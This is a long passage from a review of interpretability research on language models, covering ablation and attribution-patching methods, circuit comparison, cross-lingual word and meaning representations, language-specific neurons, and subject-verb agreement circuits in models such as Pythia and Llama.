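A dispute about the localiser centres on the choice of method. When AlKhamissi and colleagues set the language units it identified to zero, several models produced gibberish, while zeroing random units did little. Hanna and colleagues object that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even storing these outliers less precisely can ruin a model. The localiser may therefore have found outliers rather than a language network. Comparison with random units doesn't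 settle this, because a random 1% of units will miss most of the few outliers.

The objection is serious, but it probably doesn't explain every localiser result. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the t-test formula by 20, so size alone doesn't raise $t$. If outliers dominated the selection, we would also expect random labels to select the same units in both halves of the data, but they didn't when Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried them. The units their localiser selected still mattered more than random ones when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. But outliers may have made the damage in the earlier study look worse than losing language units alone would have.

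Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on one 32-billion-parameter model in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They disabled the MLP neurons most important for one language task and tested the model on other language tasks. Replacing the neurons' values with averages lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for zeros and 19.6 for patched values. Patching did the most damage because it supplies information that points to the wrong answer. Accuracy on non-language tasks fell by less than one point with each method, so the damage was largely limited to language whichever method they used.

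If performance drops when researchers ablate a unit, this suggests that the unit is necessary for the task, unless the drop is an artifact of the ablation method. It doesn't show that the unit is sufficient, just as a radio needs its fuse to play music even though the fuse doesn't decode the signal. A result is also hard to interpret when performance doesn't drop, because another component may be able to do the same job.

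### Attribution patching

Testing every unit this way takes a separate run of the model for each one, which is slow when there are millions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Researchers choose a measure of performance $m$, such as the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. They run the model once on the original input and once on the altered one, then work backwards from $m$ to find how sensitive it is to each unit. If a unit's activation is $z$ on the original input and $z'$ on the altered one, the estimated effect of swapping them is

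$$\widehat{IE} = (z' - z)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as $z$ changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is $-2 \times 0.2 = -0.4$. A second neuron whose activation changes just as much but whose gradient is zero has an estimated effect of zero. The formula therefore picks out units that both respond to the change and influence the answer.

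The estimate assumes that $m$ changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose instead that $m$ equals $z$ until $z$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. Moving $z$ from 3 to 0 would lower $m$ by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the original and altered inputs. In this example the average gradient is one third, so the estimate becomes $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = -1$, which is correct. They warn that even the improved version is better at ranking connections than at measuring their effects.

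Researchers also choose which positions in the text to examine. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, so their method would miss a neuron that responds to the word "keys" but is inactive afterwards.

### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers treat the model as a graph in which attention heads and MLPs are nodes and each edge is one component's contribution to another's input.

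Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits using 500 examples per task. They estimated the effect of every edge, ranked the edges by the size of that effect, and kept the top $n$. To test the result, they ran the model on the original sentence while every edge outside the circuit carried its value from the altered one. They summarised performance as normalised faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

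Here $m$ is the full model's score, $m_C$ is the circuit's, and $m_0$ is the model's score when it runs entirely on the altered input. If $m = 0.8$, $m_0 = -0.6$ and $m_C = 0.6$, then $F = 1.2/1.4$, or about 0.86. The circuit lacks some useful edges if $F$ is below 1, and lacks some edges that work against the right answer if $F$ is above 1. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 for each task, because reaching 1 requires many unimportant edges. On average, the circuit for matching verbs to subjects contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the one for remembering the colours of objects contained 3%.

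Circuit experiments give stronger evidence than ablation alone because they also test sufficiency, but only for a narrow task. The rest of the model still runs on "The key on the cabinet", so it supplies everything the two sentences have in common, including that the text is in English and that a verb may come next. The circuit is enough to turn "is" into "are" in that setting, but it could not write a sentence by itself.

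### Attribution graphs

Each head or MLP in a circuit usually does several things, so a circuit can show where information travels without showing what that information is. Attribution graphs use sparse features as nodes instead of heads and MLPs. To build one, researchers train transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoders to get what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a replacement model.

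They then run one prompt and hold the attention weights fixed at their values from that run. With some further simplifications, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The researchers draw the active features as nodes and these effects as edges, and remove the weak ones. For the French request, the graph might have an edge from a feature for "Madame" to one for formal address, and another from the formal address feature to the ending *-iez*.

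The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output as the original model by different steps. It includes error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and these can account for much of the effect. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to "Madame". Each graph covers a single prompt, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the same features in the original model. The training required is another limit. Hanna and colleagues left sparse features out of their comparison because they would have needed trained autoencoders for every model.

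### Comparing two circuits

To find out whether two tasks use the same mechanism, researchers can count how many edges their circuits share. Intersection over union divides the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either circuit:

$$IoU = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

If two circuits of 100 edges each share 20, they contain 180 different edges in total, so their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. That is much higher than chance. In a model with 10,000 edges, two random sets of 100 would share one edge on average.

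Differences in size also lower the measure. If a 400-edge circuit contains all of a 100-edge circuit, their intersection over union is only 0.25. Recall, the number of shared edges divided by the size of one chosen circuit, would be 1 if the smaller circuit were chosen.

Neither measure takes account of how much each edge matters. Cross-task faithfulness does, because it runs the circuit for task A on task B:

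$$F_{A \to B} = \frac{m^B_{C_A} - m^B_0}{m^B - m^B_0}$$

Suppose that each of the two circuits scores 0.85 on its own task, and that the 20 shared edges contribute 0.70 of that 0.85 in both tasks. If the effects of edges add up, and each circuit's remaining 80 edges do nothing for the other task, each circuit will score 0.70 on the other's task. If the shared edges contribute only 0.05, each will score 0.05. Intersection over union is 0.11 in both cases.

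The measures can also disagree in the other direction. If information has to pass through a chain of edges, losing one edge can block all of it. Two circuits of 100 edges each could share 90 edges, with an intersection over union of 0.82, and still fail at each other's tasks.

Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it reflects the importance of each edge, and the two measures gave them different results for language and reasoning. But a circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves out edges that would have worked against the right answer, so reporting both measures is safer than choosing one.

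### The size of the unit and the threshold

The measured size of a circuit also depends on what researchers count as a unit. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components instead of individual connections, the circuits grew to about a quarter of the model, because including a component brings in all its outgoing connections. Two studies could therefore find the same grammar mechanism and report that it uses 1% or 25% of the model.

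Papers also differ in what they mean by "neuron". Han and colleagues mean a neuron inside an MLP, while Hanna and colleagues mean one coordinate of the vector that a component adds to the residual stream. Residual-stream coordinates are largely arbitrary, so low overlap between two sets of them is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than low overlap between two sets of MLP neurons.

The threshold matters just as much. Han and colleagues took the most important MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks in four domains, one of which was language, and measured intersection over union at four cut-offs:

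| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The domains look fairly separate at the strictest cut-off, but at the loosest they look mostly shared, with only slight specialisation. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random selections of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the sharing in the last row is not due to chance. The most important neurons are specialised while the less important ones are widely shared, so a study that reports a single cut-off can show only part of the pattern.

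### Single and double dissociations

If disabling one set of neurons lowers a model's grammar score by 20 points and its arithmetic score by one, the neurons may be specific to grammar. Alternatively, the grammar test may be more fragile, so that any damage of this size would lower the grammar score first. Some studies don't even make this comparison. Hanna and colleagues criticise work that identified a "core linguistic region" by zeroing parameters and measuring the harm to language, without checking whether other abilities suffered as much.

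If disabling a second set of neurons lowered arithmetic scores by 20 points and grammar scores by one, that would rule out the explanation that grammar is simply the more fragile test, because it can't be both more and less fragile than arithmetic. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite results a double dissociation. A human example is people with aphasia who can still reason and people with semantic dementia who can still speak.

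Han and colleagues tested for dissociations by disabling the top neurons for each task and testing the model on every other task, which gave 2,070 combinations. They chose tasks on which the models did about equally well to begin with. Jamaa and colleagues found the reverse of a dissociation when they compared their two localisers. Disabling the mathematics units hurt reasoning about other minds more than disabling the units chosen for reasoning about other minds.

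A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on partly different units. It doesn't show that those units do only one job, or that the two tasks have no units in common. When researchers disable 0.1% of a model's neurons at a time, both tasks may still depend on many of the same neurons in the remaining 99.9%.

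## How words are recognised, given meaning and shared across languages

A tokenizer might split the French word *clés* (keys) into "cl" and "és", neither of which means anything by itself. A model reading the word has to combine the pieces and then use the rest of the sentence to work out which kind of keys it refers to. To write the word, it has to get from a meaning to a French word and then to that word's first token.

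### Rebuilding a word from its pieces

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model's vectors represent whole words. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, an open 32-layer model from Meta. They gave it English words that its tokenizer splits into pieces, and non-words they made by shuffling those pieces. A simple probe on the vector at the last piece told the two apart with 89% accuracy at layer 13. On the second-to-last piece of longer words, it reached only 61%, so the signal mostly appears once the word is complete.

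Next, the researchers artificially split single-token words into several tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model rebuilds the word, its vector at "ts" should resemble the token vector for "cats". At layer 15, the closest token vector was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. When the researchers added typos instead, the closest token vector was that of the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

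Many words have no token of their own, and so no token vector to compare. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last piece and inserted it into a new prompt that told the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the original pieces in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to repeat the word. The model may not represent those words as units, or it may represent them in a form that this prompt can't retrieve.

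Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified which components rebuild a word from its pieces by comparing words that share a piece. In Llama 2 7B, "po" + "or" produces a vector very similar to that of the intact word "poor", while "err" + "or" does not produce one close to "error". Since the last piece is the same, the difference must come from the first piece, through attention. In thousands of such pairs, they copied the second layer's attention output from the successful word into the failed one. This closed 53% of the gap, moving the vector about halfway towards the other word's. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%.

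Attention brings information about the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the information already there. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested. The process took one to five layers in some models and five to ten in others, depending on how the model encodes token positions.

Researchers disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon, though they claim only a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors. Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup because the match with the intact word improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero. This argument seems weak, since they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it, and the match would also improve smoothly if that output came from a discrete lookup.

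### From a word to its meaning

The model relies on the rebuilt word to answer questions about it. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and asked for their capitals, and Llama 2 7B got 88% right. When they removed the few MLP outputs that matched the country's name, in about 5% of the layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it only to 74%.

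Other layers add facts that the text does not mention. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The attribution graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got analogous results in another model using its own MLP neurons, so the finding doesn't depend on the features that a transcoder learns.

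The rest of the sentence seems to affect a word in slightly later layers than the word's own pieces do. Busigin and Pinter used only isolated words to find a direction that predicts whether the model will successfully rebuild a split word. In the third layer of Llama 2 7B, this direction worked nearly as well on new words inside sentences. It worked much less well on them in deeper layers, which they attribute to information arriving from the surrounding text. This would be the stage at which "door" or "file" could determine which kind of key *clés* means.

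### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to begin the answer. The three attribution graphs had the same overall structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt. The two paths met near the output, where features for a particular word in a particular language raised the score of the right token.

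The researchers then changed one part at a time in the original model:

- They suppressed the antonym features and turned on synonym features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot", in the right language each time.
- They replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

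Features from an English prompt also worked in Chinese, which is evidence against each language having its own store of meanings. In the synonym swap, however, the answer changed only once the features were about four times as strong as in an ordinary synonym prompt, and the experiment used six times the ordinary strength.

The sharing is also less complete than it appears in the simplified graphs. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed weak nodes. The graphs also omit a crucial step, because the antonym features seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which attribution graphs can't show. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes.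 The swaps are better evidence because they changed the original model.

In a broader test that did not depend on a well-chosen example, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active for paragraphs on many topics and for their French and Chinese translations. They measured the overlap between languages as intersection over union, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found shared representations, in models its researchers trained on different mixtures of languages. They could change the output language by altering a few features in the final layers.

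Some researchers have concluded that models work in English and translate the result. Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position and think the features in the middle layers are truly multilingual, but English is the default output. The features for largeness have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, and those languages depend more on features for their own specific words. English's default role probably reflects the training data rather than anything special about English. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) found that Chinese was dominant in a Chinese version of Llama.

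### Neurons for particular languages

A separate line of research looks for individual MLP neurons that respond to one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, fed models text in seven languages and recorded how often each neuron was active. Let $p_k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ for which a neuron's activation is above zero. Its score is the entropy of these shares after they have been rescaled to add up to one:

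$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages scores about 0.75. A neuron equally active in all seven languages scores 1.95, the maximum. Tang and colleagues selected the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons and excluded those that were rarely active in any language.

In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this method selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons, mostly because the cut-off was 1%. Their distribution is more informative. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Only 836 were for English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages.

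To see what these neurons do, Tang and colleagues set them to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

| MLP neurons disabled | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
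| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The model's performance in each language fell most when that language's own neurons were disabled, but it also fell when a related language's neurons were disabled. Disabling the Spanish neurons reduced performance in French almost as much as disabling the French ones did.

Later studies also found these neurons, but distributed differently across the layers. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied the same score to 21 languages in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons were mostly in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with few in the early layers. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also found them mainly in the upper layers. The cluster near the input may therefore be specific to some older models. Gurgurov and colleagues did confirm that related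 languages share neurons, with Swedish and Danish sharing about three quarters of theirs.

The neurons chosen also depend on the measure. Tang and colleagues' score only counts whether a neuron's activation is above zero, so it misses a neuron whose activation is always positive but much higher in French. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the whole range of a neuron's activations in each language and picks neurons whose ranges barely overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method chose 2,972 neurons for single languages and Tang and colleagues' method chose 4,587, but only 989 were chosen by both.

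The new list of neurons seems to be better. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average in the other languages avoids the problems of zeroing. This did about five times as much damage per neuron to the intended language as the older selection did, and almost none to the others. Moving random neurons just as far from their usual values did about 1% as much damage. Chinese was an exception because it had almost no neurons of its own. It shared 93% of its neurons with other languages, most often with Japanese alone, which uses many of the same characters.

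In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) chose neurons by their effect on the output rather than by their activity. Disabling those neurons mainly hurt performance in the target language, but the neurons were not exclusive to it.

### Carrying a language or selecting it

These neurons might store what a model knows about French, or they might only signal that the text is in French. The methods used to find them tend to select the second kind. Tang and colleagues required a neuron in Llama 2 70B to be active on more than half of the tokens in some language, which excludes a neuron that responds only to *clés*. A list of language neurons therefore doesn't show where a model stores its French vocabulary.

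The experiments mostly point to selection as well. When Tang and colleagues disabled the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model still expressed a climber's excitement when asked about reaching the summit of Everest, but it wrote in a mix of Traditional Chinese characters, English sentences and stray syllables in the Latin alphabet. Llama 2 70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian 40% of the time. Raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons increased this to 99% and barely changed the rated quality of the answers.

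Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer simple questions in a different language from the question's. They turned off the neurons for the question's language and turned up those for the target language, which worked in up to 55% of cases. The switch could change the content of the answer as well as its language. When they asked "Where are you from?" in Russian and forced the answer into German, the model wrote that it came from Germany.

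The signal for a language can have separate parts. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* divided the English neurons of Llama 3.1 8B into 68 with positive average activations on English text and a larger group with negative ones. The positive group could switch the output into English 96% of the time but out of English only 15% of the time. For the negative group, the rates were 71% and 75%. Methods that count only positive activations would miss the negative group, which is better at switching the output out of English.

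Besides selecting the output language, these neurons help the model process its input. The same study tested reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions, which the model can answer without writing in the language being tested. Disabling a language's neurons lowered accuracy in that language by about 5 percentage points on average, from 47%, where guessing would give 25%. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by about 9 points. Most of the model's comprehension therefore remained without these neurons. The drop does not show that the neurons store word meanings, because disabling them could also lower accuracy by giving later layers the wrong information about which language the text is in.

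If language-specific neurons held unused ability in a language, amplifying them might also improve the model's performance on tasks in that language. The evidence is mixed. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reported a negative result, while Gurgurov and colleagues found modest gains on some tasks and none on others.

Models sometimes switch languages by accident in the middle of an answer. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* attributes this to two interacting processes, one that maintains the intended language and one that represents meaning across languages. The switch tends to happen when the second process becomes too strong. Retraining only a very small set of language-related neurons reduced these accidental switches.

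### Neither a dictionary nor an even spread

The evidence does not fit a dictionary module that keeps the forms of words and their meanings together, separate from the rest of the model. Researchers can change the language and the meaning of an answer independently. The components are also spread across the model, with early layers assembling words, middle layers holding most of the shared meaning, and the form of the answer emerging late. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Gurgurov and colleagues found that tokens in the target language mostly appeared in layers 25 to 30, though a model can select a word well before it writes it.

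Partial specialisation fits the evidence better than an even spread of languages across the network, because disabling a fraction of a percent of the MLP neurons can damage one language and leave the others almost untouched. Languages share meaning in the middle layers, while processing in the first and last layers is more language-specific. The evidence for this is stronger in the last layers than in the first. Features in the first layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku were specific to a language, but newer open models had few language neurons there. Both findings can be true, since the early features may respond to particular words, and searches for language neurons would exclude such features.

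The shared middle may extend to grammar, since *The Same but Different* found evidence that English and Chinese use the same circuit where their grammar works alike. But what a model learns in one language may still be unavailable in another. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a question in English that requires combining several facts, yet fail on the same question in another language. Either the model lacks the facts in that language, or it has them but fails to retrieve them.

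## How grammar is carried out across layers and units

A model needs grammar as well as vocabulary to continue the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would write "is".

To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to register that "keys" is plural, carry that information past "cabinet" to the position where it predicts the verb, and use it there to favour the plural form. Researchers have tested language models on sentences like this since at least 2016, and researchers can now trace most of these steps inside a small model.

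### Following the number of "keys"

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers and about 131,000 MLP neurons. They used pairs of phrases that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". The main route they found uses 18 MLP neurons and one attention head.

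Ten of the neurons act at the position of "keys", in layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0). They are highly active for plural subjects, but only about as active for singular subjects as for words that aren't nouns. The model therefore seems to mark plurals and treat the singular as the default. These neurons amplify a signal that an earlier component must have created. Yao and colleagues suspect that the MLP in layer 0 creates it, because disabling that MLP at the subject ruined the model's output, but such broad damage is weak evidence for a specific role.

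In layer 13, an attention head copies the signal from "keys" to "cabinet", the last word before the verb. The residual stream at "cabinet" then has to keep the subject's number separate from the number of "cabinet" itself. The head's output has 256 dimensions, but a single direction carries the subject's number. Replacing the output's value along that direction with its average removed about 71% of the model's preference for the right verb. Doing the same to the other 255 dimensions didn't reduce the preference at all.

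The remaining eight neurons act at the position of "cabinet" in the last two layers. Some raise the score of the verb that matches the subject, and others partly counteract them.

To measure how much this route matters, Yao and colleagues divided the probability of the right verb by that of the wrong one and took the logarithm. The average was 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as likely. When they replaced the activations of the 18 neurons and the head with averages, the figure fell to 0.76. When they used activations from the phrase with the other subject instead, it fell to −2.29, so the model now favoured the wrong verb. Changing the subject itself would have taken it to −3.48. These numbers give

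$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 83\%$$

Including every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raised these figures only to 83% and 88%.

The researchers looked for the route only in phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", but it had similar effects in 80 sentences from Wikipedia and when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb. It failed when they added an adverb. They picked some of the neurons by hand. The route is the main part of the mechanism for this rule in one small model, but not all of it, and they point out that another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number.

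### How the route changes during training

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in training, so Yao and colleagues could follow the route as it formed. At first the model always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000 of 143,000, it got 99% of the pairs right, and two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important one. Neurons that had worked through a layer-15 head gradually began working through the layer-13 head instead. The model's accuracy changed little and ended at 95%, so testing only its output would have revealed almost none of these internal changes.

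The researchers also studied ten copies of a smaller Pythia model, trained from different random starting points. In every copy, the three most important heads at step 2,000 were not the same three at the end of training. The number of neurons needed at the subject also tended to fall, except in two copies whose training had suffered sudden setbacks. Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that Pythia models keep the same overall procedure for agreement while the components that carry it out change. The procedure may therefore be much more general than the claim that "head 7 in layer 13 handles agreement", which is true of one trained model at one stage.

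### Why the count depends on the units

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already traced subject-verb agreement in an even smaller model, Pythia-70M, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In one of their examples, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", not "do".

They found two pathways. In one, features that detect the number of the main subject raise the scores of all matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of a phrase or clause help move the subject's number to the end of that phrase or clause. The circuit for relative clauses such as "that the managers like" overlapped heavily with the one for phrases such as "to the cabinet", and less with the one for sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject. The model seems to have a fairly general way of carrying the subject's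 number across the words between subject and verb, even though linguists analyse these clauses and phrases differently.

The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues examined in detail explained only about a fifth of the model's performance, although fewer than 100 nodes explained most of it on average across four types of sentence. Some nodes were the autoencoders' error terms, and removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged performance.

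When Marks and colleagues repeated the search with neurons, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of the performance, far more than with features. Most of the difference came from their choice of axes. They counted as neurons the coordinates of the vectors that components output, including the vectors an MLP adds to the residual stream, and these axes are largely arbitrary. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues compared those coordinates with the neurons inside the MLPs and found that circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller. When they also used a more accurate attribution method, about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's agreement almost perfectly, roughly as few as the features needed with the same method. The count of 1,500 is therefore not evidence that a model spreads agreement thinly across its neurons.

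### Earlier evidence from trees and attention heads

Before they could trace circuits in this detail, researchers mostly looked for grammar in the geometry of a model's vectors and in its attention patterns. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced an influential method, the structural probe, in 2019. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", "keys" is one link away from "rattle". "Cabinet" is three links away, through "to" and "keys", although it stands next to the verb. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the model's vectors for two words, the probe is a matrix $B$ that researchers train so that

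$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

Connecting all the words with the shortest possible total distance then gives a predicted tree. This method recovered many of the correct links from BERT, an older model that reads a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* and found that the probes' success was uneven. Probes recovered links within set phrases well but did badly on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Accuracy fell as the linked words got further apart, and also when a type of link could depend on a wide variety of words. Those two factors, together with how much the distances varied, explained about 74% of the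 differences in accuracy between 42 types of link. The trees that probes find therefore depend partly on particular words and distances as well as on abstract grammar. According to Vigneaux and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that models use these trees.

Probes also showed roughly where grammar is. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that probes most often worked best in the middle layers. But the units involved can also be in other layers. An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, gave six models a stream of four-word sentences, each made of two two-word phrases. They looked for MLP neurons whose activations repeated every four words, like the sentences, or every two, like the phrases. The neurons that passed this first test were spread almost evenly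 across the layers. A later layer's vector can combine the work of many earlier units, so information may be easiest to read in a different layer from the one where the model computes it. In Pythia-1B, the agreement route alone runs from layer 1 to layer 15.

Attention heads seemed to show the mechanism more directly. In 2021, Ryu and Lewis identified four heads in GPT-2 that consistently attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether the model's predictions depend on these heads. In "The flower by the bed is", the next word could be "blooming", which suits the flower, or "made", which suits the bed. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to "bed", then scored the model's preference from 0, as if "bed" were the only noun, to 1, as if "flower" were.

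The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. It wasn't clear that these heads were special, because redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of comparisons. When Timkey and Linzen looked at the scores of all possible next words, the figure was only 3.5%, which is modest evidence for a special role. They used 48 sentences and one small model.

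The difference from the Pythia-1B result, where one head carried most of the signal, may come from the methods and tasks. Ryu and Lewis chose heads by where they attend, while Yao and colleagues chose theirs by their effect on the verb. GPT-2 had also already been given the verb and had to relate the next word to the right noun. A head can attend to the subject without much affecting the output, for example if another component supplies the same information. Timkey and Linzen suggest that such heads may also be left over from an earlier stage of training. They couldn't test this in GPT-2, whose intermediate copies are not public, but some heads in Pythia did lose their importance as training went on.

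### Whether different rules use the same units

A circuit for one rule can't show whether a model has a general mechanism for grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used their localiser to compare 67 phenomena from BLiMP, the test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they selected the most responsive 1% of residual-stream coordinates.

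These selections were stable across halves of the data. When the researchers set the selected coordinates to zero and tested the models on new pairs, accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random coordinates. The average drop varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.72 in Mistral 7B, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B. Accuracy did not fall more on phenomena with more stable units, so a coordinate's reliable response to a rule doesn't show how much the model depends on it.

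The main result is about which phenomena share coordinates. Selections for different phenomena usually had little in common, but those for agreement were an exception:

| Kind of agreement | Example | Overlap within this kind | Overlap with other kinds of agreement | Overlap with other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "these keys" | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | "the keys are" | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
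| Pronoun and antecedent | "the girls saw themselves" | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Some categories from linguistics did not correspond to any grouping in the models. Phenomena involving quantifiers, for example, shared about 2% of their coordinates with each other and 3% with the rest of BLiMP, compared with the 1% expected by chance. No coordinate in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared one, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52 of them.

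Agreement units might respond to any change of wording, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues added a control. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule. The units that distinguished the new sentences from the originals overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. The researchers conclude that the agreement units primarily capture syntax, because the units for different kinds of agreement overlap more than that. But 13.3% is far above chance and exceeds the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena, so some agreement units probably respond to changes in the words as well as to broken rules.

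The shared coordinates might represent grammatical number rather than agreement itself, since English agreement is mostly a matter of singular and plural. The study did not test whether disabling the units for one kind of agreement impairs the others, which would show whether the model depends on the sharing.

### Agreement in other languages

Other languages help to separate agreement from number. Russian adjectives also agree with nouns in gender and case. In Gemma, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of Russian agreement shared 22% to 26% of their coordinates with each other and 16% to 19% with other phenomena. The difference is in the same direction as in English but much smaller.

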